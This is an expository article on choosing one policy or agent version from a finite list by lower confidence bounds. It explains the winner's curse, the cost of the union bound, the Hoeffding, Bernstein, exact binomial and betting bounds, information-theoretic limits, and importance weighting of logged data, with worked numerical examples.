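# Choosing one policy from a finite set by lower confidence bounds on value, and what the union bound costs

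## The choice to be made, and why the highest score overstates

Selection by lower confidence bounds is a statistical method for choosing one option from a finite list when the only evidence about each option is noisy data. For each option, the user computes a number that the option's true performance will very probably reach or exceed. The user then picks the option with the highest number and reports that number as a level of performance to expect. Such choices arise in online advertising, medicine, public spending and software development.

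Suppose a team has 20 versions of a software agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, such as fixing a reported bug. The team runs each version 1,000 times on the kind of tasks the agent will face in use, and records each run as a success or a failure. It must deploy one version and tell its customers what success rate to expect.

Each version is a policy: a fixed rule, possibly random, for which action to take in each situation. The value of a policy is the reward it brings on average in use, on a scale from 0 to 1. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, write it as

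v(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | x) r(x, a) ],

where x is a situation, π(a | x) is the probability that policy π takes action a in that situation, r(x, a) is the average reward that follows, and the expectation E runs over the situations that occur. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, an agent's value is its long-run success rate. The 20 versions form the candidate set, and N stands for their number.

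The team can't observe a policy's value directly, so it estimates the value from the share of the 1,000 runs that succeeded. This estimate varies from test to test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran software agents ten times each on the same 500 bug-repair tasks, changing nothing between runs. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. One agent that solved 23.9% of the tasks on average solved 21.4% in one run and 26.4% in another. Because the tasks stayed the same, these gaps don't include the variation that comes from which tasks happen to be in the test.

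A lower bound is a number computed from the data that lies at or below the value with a stated probability. The error probability, δ, is how large a chance of a false statement the user will accept, and the width is the distance between the estimate and the lower bound. For a version with 600 successes in 1,000 independent runs, the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or about 0.0155. The usual lower bound for δ = 0.05 lies 1.645 standard errors below the estimate, at about 0.5745, so its width is 0.0255. The 5% means that if the team repeated the whole test many times, about one bound in twenty would be above the version's true value.

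### Direct trials and logged data

The team can try every candidate directly, since a failed test run only takes some computing time and harms nobody. A hospital with 20 candidate rules for dosing a drug usually can't do this. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning (the learning of policies from rewards) in healthcare, describes live trials of learned treatment policies as rarely feasible because of the risk to patients. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) studies the choice of advertisements on the website of a company with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, where a bad policy would lose a lot of money before anyone noticed. Clicks were also so rare that a small live trial would have provided little information. In the paper's simulator, built from the site's data, choosing between two classes of advertisement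 at random earned a click only about 0.38% of the time.

Organisations like these usually have logged data, which are records of situations, actions and rewards collected while another policy, the logging policy, was running. Hospital records, for example, show which dose a doctor gave each patient and how the patient fared. Estimating a candidate's value from such records is called off-policy evaluation. Its standard tool, importance weighting, gives more weight to records in which the logging policy acted as the candidate would be likely to act. One set of logs can be used to evaluate all 20 candidates, whereas the direct trial in the example takes 20,000 runs.

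Unlike direct trials, logs also hold no evidence about actions that the logging policy never took, and little about actions it seldom took. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) points out that existing methods therefore fail for new actions and when the logging policy was deterministic, meaning it always took the same action in the same situation. Nam, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates*, give new drugs as the standard example. Evaluating a policy that prescribes a drug absent from the records requires new data, and the trial takes years if the outcome of interest takes years to appear. In practice this restricts the candidate set. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) concludes that a clinical policy can be evaluated reliably from doctors' records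 only if it stays close enough to what they already do.

### A good choice and a true statement

The team wants to use its data to choose a good version and to state a success rate that the chosen version will reach. These two goals are easy to confuse. Regret is the value of the best candidate minus the value of the chosen one, and it measures how good the choice is. For the stated rate, Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, use the term "reporting guarantee" to mean an assurance that the chosen policy delivers at least the stated level with a probability fixed in advance.

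The team can make a good choice without making a true promise, and vice versa. If all 20 versions succeed 60% of the time, the team's regret is zero whichever version it takes, but a promise of 63% would still be false. A promise of "at least 0%" is always true but useless, so the stated level should be as high as the data allow.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, connect the two aims with an identity. The regret equals the score's excess over the chosen version's true value minus its excess over the best available true value. Suppose the chosen version scored 0.63 and has a true value of 0.60, while the best version on the list has a true value of 0.62. The two excesses are 0.03 and 0.01, so the regret is 0.02. A score can therefore be close to the best achievable value and still be a poor forecast for the version that goes into service.

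Which aim matters more depends on the decision. A firm that replaces a working system needs to know how large the improvement is, because the change costs money. A firm that must start with one of several untried systems may care mostly about regret. In simulations of randomized experiments, Berman and colleagues found that no single method was best for every aim. Choosing the option with the highest average kept regret low, but that average was the best forecast of that option's performance only when the options differed widely.

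### How far the highest score overstates

Suppose again that every one of the 20 versions succeeds 60% of the time. Each score then has a mean of 0.60 and a standard error of about 0.0155. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score averages 0.60 + 1.87 × 0.0155, or about 0.629. The probability that the top score is at or below the true 0.60 is roughly one in a million.

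Each of the 20 scores is right on average, but the top score tends to be too high because the team picked it for being high, and good luck can make a score high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who chooses this way and takes the estimate at face value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Statisticians also call this effect the winner's curse.

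Subtracting the usual margin of error does not solve the problem. A top score of 0.629 has an ordinary 95% lower bound of about 0.6035, which is still above the true value. With 20 equal candidates, the winner's bound is too high whenever at least one of the 20 scores is more than 1.645 standard errors above the true value. The probability of this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, compared with the nominal error rate of 5%. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) makes the general point that choosing the best performer invalidates conclusions based on standard measures of uncertainty.

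The overstatement grows with the number of candidates, because it becomes more likely that at least one scores well above its true value by chance. It also grows with the noise in the scores, because the chance errors are larger. The table gives the average overstatement, in percentage points, when every candidate's true success rate is 60% and the scores are independent. The figures use the normal approximation, which is rough for 100 runs.

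| Runs per candidate | 2 candidates | 5 candidates | 20 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The overstatement depends more on the noise in each score than on the number of candidates. Going from 20 candidates to 100 raises it by about a third, while cutting the runs from 1,000 to 100 more than triples it. These figures assume that each version is tested on its own sample of tasks. If all 20 are tested on the same 1,000 tasks, an easy batch raises every score and gives no version an advantage. Only the error that the versions do not share can then determine which one scores highest, and the top score averages somewhat less than 0.629.

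Choosing the highest score also favours whichever version the team has tested least. Suppose the team had time to run one version only 50 times. Its standard error would be about 0.07, and even if it were no better than the rest, its score would exceed 0.629 in roughly one test out of three. Chernozhukov and colleagues describe the same problem with two policies. A has the slightly higher estimate, and B has the much smaller standard error. A's lead may be due only to imprecision, so there is a case for choosing B.

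Real candidates are seldom all equal, and true differences shrink the overstatement because a clearly better candidate wins without needing luck. Smith and Winkler calculated this for three options whose estimates each have a standard deviation of 1. The winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average if the options are equal, 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart, 0.21 at two, and 0.07 at three. The overstatement figures for unequal options come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which replaced figures that were too small because of a simulation error (0.22 instead of 0.54, for example). The probability of choosing the best option rises from 0.33 when the options are equal to 0.98 when they are three standard deviations apart.

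*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a general formula for candidates whose true values and errors both follow normal distributions. If the values scatter with standard deviation s, the errors are independent with standard error e, and there are 20 candidates, the top score overstates its candidate's true value by 1.87 × e² / √(s² + e²) on average. The team's agents have e = 0.0155, so the average overstatement is 0.029 if the versions all have the same true value, 0.020 if their values scatter as much as the errors do, and 0.009 if their values scatter with a standard deviation of 0.05. The team does not know s, so it cannot correct the top score by deducting a fixed amount.

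Measurements on working systems show that the highest score overstates performance and that more data reduces the gap, as the theory predicts. Hu and Tang studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best on a small test set. The final score exceeded accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 points when the test set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The gap also shrinks with more data for a single choice from a fixed list, but these sizes do not apply to that case because the systems chose repeatedly using the same items.

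Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) separated luck from merit more directly in *The Resolution Hypothesis*. They tested 100 written sets of advice for a software agent, running each set 16 times on each of ten tasks. Keeping the best of K sets for each task appeared to raise the success rate from 49.2% for K = 1 to 61.8% for K = 100. They then calculated the curve that 100 equally good sets would have produced under the same procedure, and the real curve ended only 3.3 to 3.4 points above it. Some sets were better than others, but most of the apparent gain came from selecting lucky scores. Luck also affected the choice itself. In a second pool, a rule that compared a single run of each set picked the better of two sets 49.7% of the time, no better than a coin toss.

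### Origin of the method, and its steps

The use of lower bounds for this purpose is fairly recent. In 2015 Thomas and colleagues computed a high-confidence lower bound on the value of a policy from the records of other policies. On 100,000 recorded attempts at a standard control exercise, in which an underpowered car must build up momentum to climb a hill, their estimate was 0.191 and their 95% lower bound 0.154. Thomas's 2015 dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, presents this as the first way to give users of any reinforcement learning algorithm such confidence in a newly proposed policy. A companion paper by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, extended the approach from evaluating policies to choosing them. The user sets a performance level and a δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below that level with probability at most δ. In 2021 Kuzborskij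 and colleagues formulated the problem for a finite set of policies and called it "best-policy selection". They computed a lower bound for each policy from logged data, chose the policy with the highest bound, and warned that choosing by the plain estimate can lead to "dramatic losses". Chernozhukov and colleagues, working in economics, choose from a menu of policies in the same way and also report the highest bound as the level of welfare to expect.

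In order, the procedure is as follows.

1. Fix the candidate set and the error probability δ before looking at the results.
2. Run every candidate, or obtain logged data together with the probabilities with which the logging policy chose its actions.
3. Compute an estimate and a lower bound for each candidate, with widths large enough that all N bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The simplest way is to allow each bound an error probability of δ/N, which the union bound justifies; for 20 candidates and δ = 0.05 that is 0.0025 each.
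4. Choose the candidate with the highest lower bound (pessimistic selection), and not the one with the highest estimate (greedy selection).
5. State that candidate's lower bound, the reported bound, as the value it will reach with probability at least 1 − δ.

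## Bounding every candidate at once, and what the union bound costs

A separate 95% lower bound for each version is not enough when the team picks the version with the highest score. Each of the 20 bounds has a 5% chance of being false, meaning that it lies above the version's true value, so on average one of the 20 is false. If the team picked a version at random, that version's bound would still hold 95% of the time. Picking the highest score makes a false bound more likely, because a bound is false when its version's score is unusually high.

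The effect is strongest when the candidates are equally good. If 20 such candidates are tested independently, the top scorer's bound has a 64% chance of being false, as calculated earlier. That chance is 10% for 2 candidates, 23% for 5 and 99% for 100.

Picking the version with the highest lower bound doesn't help. If the intervals all have the same width, that is also the version with the highest estimate. Even if the widths differ, whenever any of the 20 lower bounds is above the value that all the versions share, the highest one is too.

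For independently tested candidates, 64% is the worst case, because the chosen version's bound can only be false if at least one of the 20 bounds is. If four versions tie for best and the other 16 are too far behind to be chosen by chance, the chance that the chosen version's bound is false is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. If one version is far ahead of all the others, it is 5%. The team doesn't know which case it is in, so it needs bounds that work in all of them.

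### Dividing the error probability among the candidates

The fix is to lower each bound enough that all of them hold at once with probability 1 − δ. Let vᵢ be the value of candidate i, Lᵢ its lower bound, and Fᵢ the event that the bound is false, meaning Lᵢ > vᵢ.

1. The team computes each bound with error probability δ/N, so P(Fᵢ) ≤ δ/N for every i.
2. By the union bound, P(at least one Fᵢ) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(F_N).
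3. The sum has N terms, none of them larger than δ/N, so it is at most δ.
4. Therefore Lᵢ ≤ vᵢ for all N candidates at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Only step 2 needs justifying. Suppose the team repeats the whole test many times and counts the false bounds each time. The sum in step 2 is the average of that count. Every repetition with a false bound adds at least 1 to the total, so the share of repetitions with a false bound can't be larger than the average count. With 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, the average count is 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05, compared with 1 for ordinary 95% bounds.

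Averages add up in this way whether or not the quantities are related, so the candidates need not be independent. The guarantee still holds if the team runs all 20 versions on the same tasks, or includes two versions that differ by one line of code. It also holds however the team chooses a version. The chosen version's bound is one of the N that hold together, so, as Chernozhukov and colleagues point out, the selection needs no further correction.

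The list must not depend on the test data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard inequalities, with the union bound included, for a finite set that is independent of the data. If the team ran 200 versions on the test tasks and kept the best 20 for its list, N is 200.

The shares of δ can be unequal, as long as they add up to δ and the team fixes them before it sees the results. The team can also assign part of δ to other statements that it needs to be true. For example, Chen and colleagues use ln(4N/δ) instead of ln(N/δ) when they analyse selection by lower bounds. Half of their δ covers the chance that the data contain too few observations of the best candidate. The other half covers an upper and a lower bound for every candidate, which makes 2N events with probability δ/(4N) each. As the next calculation shows, such additions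 widen the bounds only slightly.

### The price in data

To turn the error probability δ/N into a width, the team needs an inequality that connects the two. The simplest is Hoeffding's, published in 1963. It applies to independent scores between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution. For n runs, the probability that the average score exceeds the true value by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ/N and solving for t gives

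width = √( ln(N/δ) / (2n) ).

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, state the same formula for the losses of a finite set of prediction rules. It also applies to rewards between 0 and 1, because one minus such a reward is a loss in the same range.

The proof shows why N ends up inside a logarithm. For a score X with mean v and any positive number λ, Hoeffding proved that e^(λ(X − v) − λ²/8) is at most 1 on average. If the runs are independent, the product of these terms over all n runs is also at most 1 on average. A positive quantity with an average of at most 1 can reach N/δ with probability at most δ/N (this is Markov's inequality). Taking logarithms, the average score exceeds v by less than

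ln(N/δ) / (λn) + λ/8,

except with probability δ/N. The choice λ = √(8 ln(N/δ)/n) makes this expression as small as possible and yields the width above. When the average score really is too high by a fixed amount, the product grows exponentially with the number of runs, so a threshold N times as high takes only an extra amount of data proportional to ln N.

The table gives the width for δ = 0.05 and 1,000 runs per candidate, and the number of runs needed to keep the width at 0.039, its value for a single candidate.

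| Candidates | Error probability for each | Width with 1,000 runs | Runs per candidate for a width of 0.039 | Multiple of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.039 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 0.055 | 2,000 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.070 | 3,300 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000005 | 0.092 | 5,600 | 5.6 |

The first few candidates added to the list widen the bounds the most. Going from one candidate to 20 widens them by 0.016, and going from 20 to 1,000 widens them by about the same amount. Keeping the width at 0.039 takes about 230 more runs per candidate each time the list doubles, however long it already is. N and δ enter the formula only through their ratio, so bounding 20 candidates at δ = 0.05 takes as many runs per candidate as bounding one at δ = 0.0025.

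These figures are runs per candidate. In a direct trial each candidate needs its own runs, so the total for 20 candidates rises from 20,000 runs to 40,000, and a million candidates would take 5.6 billion. Comparing that many makes sense only if one data set can be used to evaluate them all, as logged data can.

The formula also works when the candidates have different numbers of runs, with each candidate's own n in its width. The version that the team had time to run only 50 times has a width of 0.245, so it would have to score 0.79 for its lower bound to match that of a version that scored 0.60 in 1,000 runs.

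### Taking the variance into account

Hoeffding's width is the same for every candidate with the same number of runs. Maurer and Pontil complain that this gives a "uniformly blurred view" of the candidates, because some are much easier to measure than others. Over 1,000 runs, the standard error is 0.0069 for a version that succeeds 95% of the time and 0.0155 for one that succeeds 60% of the time, but both get a width of 0.055.

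An older result, Bennett's inequality, does take the variance into account. With error probability δ for a single candidate, its width is √(2 × variance × ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n). The user can't compute this, since it contains the true variance, which is as unknown as the true value. Maurer and Pontil replaced the true variance by the sample variance V, the variance of the observed scores. With the union bound over N candidates, their width is

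√( 2V ln(2N/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2N/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

This is called an empirical Bernstein bound because it resembles Bernstein's inequality but uses only observable quantities. Its constants come from a second, smaller use of the union bound. The sample variance may be too low by chance, so Maurer and Pontil split each candidate's error probability equally between Bennett's inequality and the variance estimate, which is why the logarithm contains 2N instead of N. They also show that the true standard deviation is unlikely to exceed the sample one by more than √(2 ln(2N/δ)/(n − 1)). Putting this allowance into Bennett's inequality adds 2 ln(2N/δ)/(n − 1) to the width. Together with the 1/3 already there, this makes the factor 7/3, so most of the last term comes from not knowing the variance.

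For the 20 versions, ln(2N/δ) is ln 800, or 6.68. A version with 600 successes in 1,000 runs has a variance term of 0.057 and a range term of 0.016, giving a width of 0.072, which is wider than Hoeffding's 0.055. With 950 successes, the variance term falls to 0.025 and the range term stays the same, so the width is 0.041. With 1,000 runs and 20 versions, the empirical Bernstein bound is narrower than Hoeffding's only for success rates above about 87% or below about 13%.

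The bound needs the range term because a small sample variance can be misleading. If all 1,000 runs succeed, the sample variance is zero and the variance term vanishes, but the version may still fail once in 500 runs. The range term, named for the range of the scores (here from 0 to 1), allows for failures too rare to have shown up. It shrinks as 1/n, while the variance term shrinks as 1/√n, so with enough data the range term hardly matters. For large n, the width is about 2√V times Hoeffding's, which is 44% of Hoeffding's width for a version that succeeds 95% of the time.

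As the number of candidates N increases, the variance term grows with √(ln(2N/δ)) and the range term grows faster, with ln(2N/δ). With 950 successes in 1,000 runs, the variance term is 0.019 and the range term is 0.009 for a single candidate. For a million candidates, both terms are 0.041, and their total of 0.082 is not much smaller than Hoeffding's 0.092. A long list of candidates therefore removes much of the benefit of low variance unless the number of runs is also large.

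### Exact bounds for successes and failures

When every run is either a success or a failure, the user can get a tighter bound. The variance is then p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it need not be estimated separately. Chen and colleagues state a tail bound for this case. When it is applied to failures, the probability that a version with true failure rate q has an observed failure rate of q − a or less in n runs is at most e^(−a²n/(2q)). Solving for q gives an upper bound on the failure rate, and therefore a lower bound on the success rate. For 950 successes, the width is 0.031.

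The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, uses binomial probabilities directly instead of an inequality. For any success rate p, a computer can calculate the probability of 600 or more successes in 1,000 independent runs. This probability is about one half at p = 0.60 and falls as p falls, reaching 0.0025 at about p = 0.5555. The lower bound is therefore about 0.5555, because at any smaller success rate a result at least as good as the observed one would have a probability below 0.0025. The chance that the bound exceeds the true success rate is never more than 0.0025, and is usually a little less because the number of successes must be a whole number.

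The table compares the widths for one of 20 versions after 1,000 runs.

| Bound, at error probability 0.0025 | 600 successes | 950 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.072 | 0.041 |
| Tail bound on failures | 0.075 | 0.031 |
| Exact binomial | 0.044 | 0.023 |

The exact bound is the narrowest in both columns, and there is little reason to use another for plain success counts. When 20 versions all succeed 60% of the time, the typical top score is 0.629. For that score, the exact lower bound at error probability 0.0025 is about 0.585, slightly below the true rate of 0.6, while the ordinary 95% lower bound is above it.

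The normal approximation may be adequate for one candidate but not for many, because dividing δ by N moves each calculation further into the tail of the distribution, where the approximation is less reliable. Using it here means subtracting 2.807 standard errors instead of 1.645. This gives a width of 0.0435 for 600 successes, which is close to the exact one, but 0.019 for 950 successes, which is too narrow. A version that truly succeeds 95% of the time would get a false bound from this formula in about 0.6% of tests, more than twice the permitted 0.25%. For 20 such versions tested independently, the chance of at least one false bound would be about 11% instead of 5%.

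The exact bounds also show that Hoeffding's inequality understates how much more data a longer list needs. In the earlier table, going from one candidate to 20 doubled the data. At a 60% success rate, the normal approximation is accurate enough to give a better estimate of the multiple, which is (2.807/1.645)², or 2.9. For 1,000 candidates the multiple is 5.6, and for a million it is 10.5. Hoeffding's multiples are lower only because its width for a single candidate is already about 50% larger than necessary. The exact bound still needs fewer runs in total. Holding 20 candidates to a width of 0.039 takes about 1,300 runs each with the exact bound and 2,000 with Hoeffding's.

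### Partial credit, and bounds from betting

Many tests give partial credit, such as the share of a task's requirements that the agent met. The exact binomial bound does not apply to such scores, and Hoeffding's bound can be very loose. Suppose a version's scores average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 20 candidates and 1,000 runs, Hoeffding's width is still 0.055, while the empirical Bernstein width is 0.027, more than half of which comes from the range term.

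For scores like these, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, derive bounds from an imaginary game. For each possible value m between 0 and 1, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on every run that the score will be higher than m. A score of X multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(X − m), where λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler chooses before seeing the score. If the true value is m, the game is fair, and no betting system can make money on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the gambler ever reaches 1/α units is then at most α, so the user can rule out m if the gambler reaches 1/α. The user takes the smallest m that remains as the lower bound.

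The union bound raises the sum that the gambler has to reach. With δ = 0.05, the sum is 20 units for one candidate and 400 for 20 candidates. A gambler with a steady advantage multiplies the money at a steady rate, so reaching 400, which is 20 × 20, takes about twice as long as reaching 20. Hoeffding's table shows the same doubling.

*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out that the Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds are special cases of this scheme, and that results in practice depend mainly on how the gambler bets. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas adjust the bets to the scores seen so far, so that a low variance leads to larger bets and faster gains. They also use the same reasoning to derive a simpler bound of the empirical Bernstein type. As n grows, its one-sided width approaches √(2 × variance × ln(1/α)/n), the width Bernstein's inequality would give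 if the variance were known. In the partial-credit example this limit is 0.011. Maurer and Pontil's bound has 2/α in place of 1/α, which makes it only about 5% wider in the limit at α = 0.0025. At 1,000 runs, its range term adds more width than this.

In simulations with scores that averaged 0.25 and varied little, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found the betting intervals narrower than the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein ones. *Proposer of the vote of thanks to Waudby-Smith and Ramdas* (2023), which opened a statistics journal's discussion of their paper, describes the new bounds as beating the best known ones "sometimes by vast margin", even when the number of observations is fixed in advance.

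For successes and failures, the exact binomial bound is still preferable if the number of runs is fixed. A gambler who knew beforehand that 600 of the 1,000 runs would succeed, and who used the best constant λ for each m, would rule out only values below 0.546, a width of 0.054 compared with 0.044 for the exact bound. But a betting bound can hold at every point of the test at once, so the team can watch the results come in and stop when it likes. The exact bound is valid only if the number of runs doesn't depend on the results.

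### How much the union bound wastes

The union bound adds up each candidate's probability of having a false bound. This sum counts a test more than once when two or more bounds are false in it, so the true probability of at least one false bound is below δ. How far below depends on how the candidates' errors are related.

The union bound loses very little when the candidates are independent. If each of the 20 bounds has error probability x, they all hold with probability (1 − x)²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.95 gives x = 0.00256, compared with 0.0025 under the union bound. Using the larger value in Hoeffding's formula would save about 4 runs in 1,000. At x = 0.0025, the chance that at least one bound is false is 4.9%, just under the 5% the team had accepted. For δ = 0.05 and any number of candidates N, the exact value of x is at most 2.6% larger than δ/N.

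The union bound is exact when no two confidence bounds are ever false together, because the probability that some bound is false is then exactly the sum of the N shares. A user who knows nothing about how the errors are related therefore can't safely give every candidate more than δ/N.

In the opposite case, the 20 versions are copies of one program and the team gives them all the same 1,000 scores, so the 20 bounds are either all true or all false. An ordinary 95% bound, with a Hoeffding width of 0.039, would be enough, and the extra 0.016 from the union bound is unnecessary.

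Real lists usually lie somewhere between. Versions of one agent, tested on the same tasks, tend to succeed and fail together, so their errors overlap. But moderate overlap reduces the width only slightly, again because the width depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. If the 20 versions were ten identical pairs, the formula should use 10, and the width would fall only from 0.055 to 0.051. If 1,000 candidates were 20 programs in 50 copies each, it would fall from 0.070 to 0.055, and the original width could be reached with about 40% less data. Methods that measure the overlap, such as Chernozhukov and colleagues' use of the joint distribution of the errors, are therefore most useful for long lists of similar candidates.

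The union bound may also be stricter than the team needs, because it guards against an error in any of the 20 bounds and the team reports only one. If one version is so far ahead that the team would pick it in any repetition of the test, the chance that the reported bound is false is 0.25%, not 5%. When all 20 versions are equally good, the chance is close to 5%.

### Why some dependence on ln N remains

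Better inequalities and knowledge of the overlap can reduce the extra runs a long list requires, but no method can eliminate them in the worst case. The proof shows that when candidates are independent and nearly equal, the data do not contain enough information to identify the best one unless the number of runs grows with ln N.

The team could be in any of N possible worlds. In world j, version j succeeds with probability ½ + ε and every other version succeeds with probability ½. The team runs each version n times and must then identify the best one, which is equivalent to identifying the world. Any two worlds differ only in the success rates of two versions, so only the data from those two versions help tell the worlds apart.

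The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how strongly data from one distribution count, on average, as evidence against another. For a single run with success probability p under one hypothesis and q under the other, Chen and colleagues show that the divergence is at most (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)). This bound is about 4ε² when the probabilities are ½ and ½ + ε. Divergences add up over independent runs, so the 2n runs whose distributions differ between two worlds give a total of at most about 8nε².

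Fano's lemma converts this into a limit on what any method can achieve. In the form that Chen and colleagues give, suppose that the divergences of the worlds from one reference world average no more than β ln(N − 1), for some β between 0 and 1. Then any rule for naming the world is wrong, averaged over the N worlds, with probability at least

ln(N/2) / ln(N − 1) − β.

To be wrong no more than 5% of the time, the team needs a β large enough to bring this down to 0.05. Putting in the 8nε² and solving for n gives, approximately,

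n ≥ [ ln(N/2) − 0.05 ln(N − 1) ] / (8ε²).

For a lead of two percentage points (ε = 0.02), this comes to about 670 runs per candidate for 20 candidates, 1,830 for 1,000 and 3,880 for a million. Fano's lemma is the right tool here because it keeps the factor in question, the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Chen and colleagues also give a simpler argument based on Pinsker's inequality, but they note that it generally loses that factor.

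This limit on choosing a version also applies to the bound that the team reports. Suppose the reported bound is true and lies less than ε below the value of the best version. The chosen version must then be the best one, since all the others are worse by ε. A method that regularly reported such a bound would therefore regularly identify the best version, so it needs at least as many runs as Fano's lemma requires for that.

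The dependence on δ is also unavoidable. The corresponding result for two candidates is that the probability of a wrong choice is at least ¼e^(−8nε²), so keeping that probability at or below δ requires n to be at least ln(1/(4δ))/(8ε²). The logarithm in Hoeffding's width, ln(N/δ), is the sum of ln N and ln(1/δ), and these two results show that neither term can be dropped in general.

The argument shows how the number of runs must grow with N, but its constants are too loose to give the number itself. Practical methods need several times as many runs as the figures above. The argument also assumes that every version gets the same number of runs, chosen in advance. The formula does not apply to a team that drops weak versions partway through the test and uses the remaining runs on the leaders.

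## Computing the bounds from logged data

The bounds so far apply when a team has run every policy itself. Logged data come from a different policy, so the team has to correct for the difference before computing a bound. The correction makes some records count far more than others, and bounds designed for scores between 0 and 1 then become very wide or useless. Since 2015, researchers have developed several bounds that work better on such data.

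### Importance weighting

Suppose the team already runs an agent that chooses at random how to handle each bug report. With probability 0.9 it patches the code at once, and with probability 0.1 it first writes a test that reproduces the bug. The team has 1,000 records. In 900 of them the agent patched at once, and 450 of those attempts succeeded. In the other 100 it wrote a test first, and 70 succeeded.

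The team is considering a version that would write a test first with probability 0.8. The old agent's success rate of 52% is a poor estimate for this candidate, which would choose the better action much more often. To correct for this, the team multiplies each reward by an importance weight, the probability that the candidate takes the recorded action divided by the probability that the logging policy took it. The weight is 0.8/0.1 = 8 for a record with a test and 0.2/0.9 = 0.222 for a record without one. With Wᵢ for the weight and Rᵢ for the reward in record i, the estimate is

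(1/n) Σᵢ WᵢRᵢ = (450 × 0.222 + 70 × 8) / 1,000 = 0.66.

Working directly from the success rate of each action gives the same answer, 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66.

The estimate is unbiased because the logging probability cancels. An action that the logging policy takes with probability π₀(a | x) contributes its reward times π(a | x)/π₀(a | x), so on average it contributes π(a | x) times its reward, as it would if the candidate were running. The user needs the correct logging probabilities, but no model of the rewards and no knowledge of how often each situation occurs. The logging policy must also have some chance of taking every action that the candidate might take. If it never takes one of them, that action's rewards are missing from the estimate, which is then too low on average. Thomas and colleagues point out that a lower bound remains valid even then, since rewards are never negative.

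Weighting makes the estimate much noisier. In the example, its standard error is 0.064, compared with 0.015 for 1,000 direct runs of a version with the same success rate. The variance is 18 times as large, so the 1,000 records estimate the success rate about as precisely as 55 direct runs would.

Part of this noise is easy to remove. Suppose that by chance the old agent had written a test first 110 times instead of 100, with the same success rate for each action. The estimate would rise from 0.66 to 0.715, merely because more records had a weight of 8. The self-normalised estimate avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

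Σᵢ WᵢRᵢ / Σᵢ Wᵢ.

The surplus of tests now raises the denominator as well, and the estimate is 0.663. An estimate computed this way always lies between 0 and 1, unlike the plain weighted average, but it is slightly biased because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

The effective sample size shows roughly how many direct runs the self-normalised estimate is worth. It is

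n_eff = (Σᵢ Wᵢ)² / Σᵢ Wᵢ²,

which equals n when all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 when a single record has nearly all the weight. For the two-action example it is 155. In a simulated problem that Kuzborskij and colleagues describe as a moderate mismatch between the policies, 10,000 records had an effective sample size of 655. The formula is a useful warning, but putting n_eff in place of n in Hoeffding's inequality does not give a valid bound, because n_eff itself depends on which actions the logging policy happened to take.

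### Why rare large weights break ordinary bounds

Suppose the old agent wrote a test first only once in 1,000 attempts on average, and the candidate would always do so. Each record in which the old agent wrote a test first then has a weight of 1,000. With 1,000 records, there is a 37% chance that the logs contain no such record, which makes the estimate 0. One success among such records makes the estimate 1, and two make it 2. The estimate is right on average, but if the true value is 0.7, no single estimate is close to it.

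Hoeffding's inequality remains valid if the user multiplies its width by the largest possible weighted reward. With a largest weight of 8, the width for one of 20 candidates rises from 0.055 to 0.44, so the estimate of 0.66 has a lower bound of 0.22. With a largest weight of 1,000, the lower bound is far below zero.

The problem is worse when a policy takes a sequence of actions, because the weight is the product of the ratios at every step. In Thomas and colleagues' hill-climbing exercise, each attempt had 20 steps, so a ratio of about 3 at every step would give a weight of more than a billion. The largest weighted reward in 100,000 attempts was only about 316, but the inequalities depend on the largest possible value. For an average of 0.191, Hoeffding's lower bound was −5,831,000 and the empirical Bernstein bound was −129,703.

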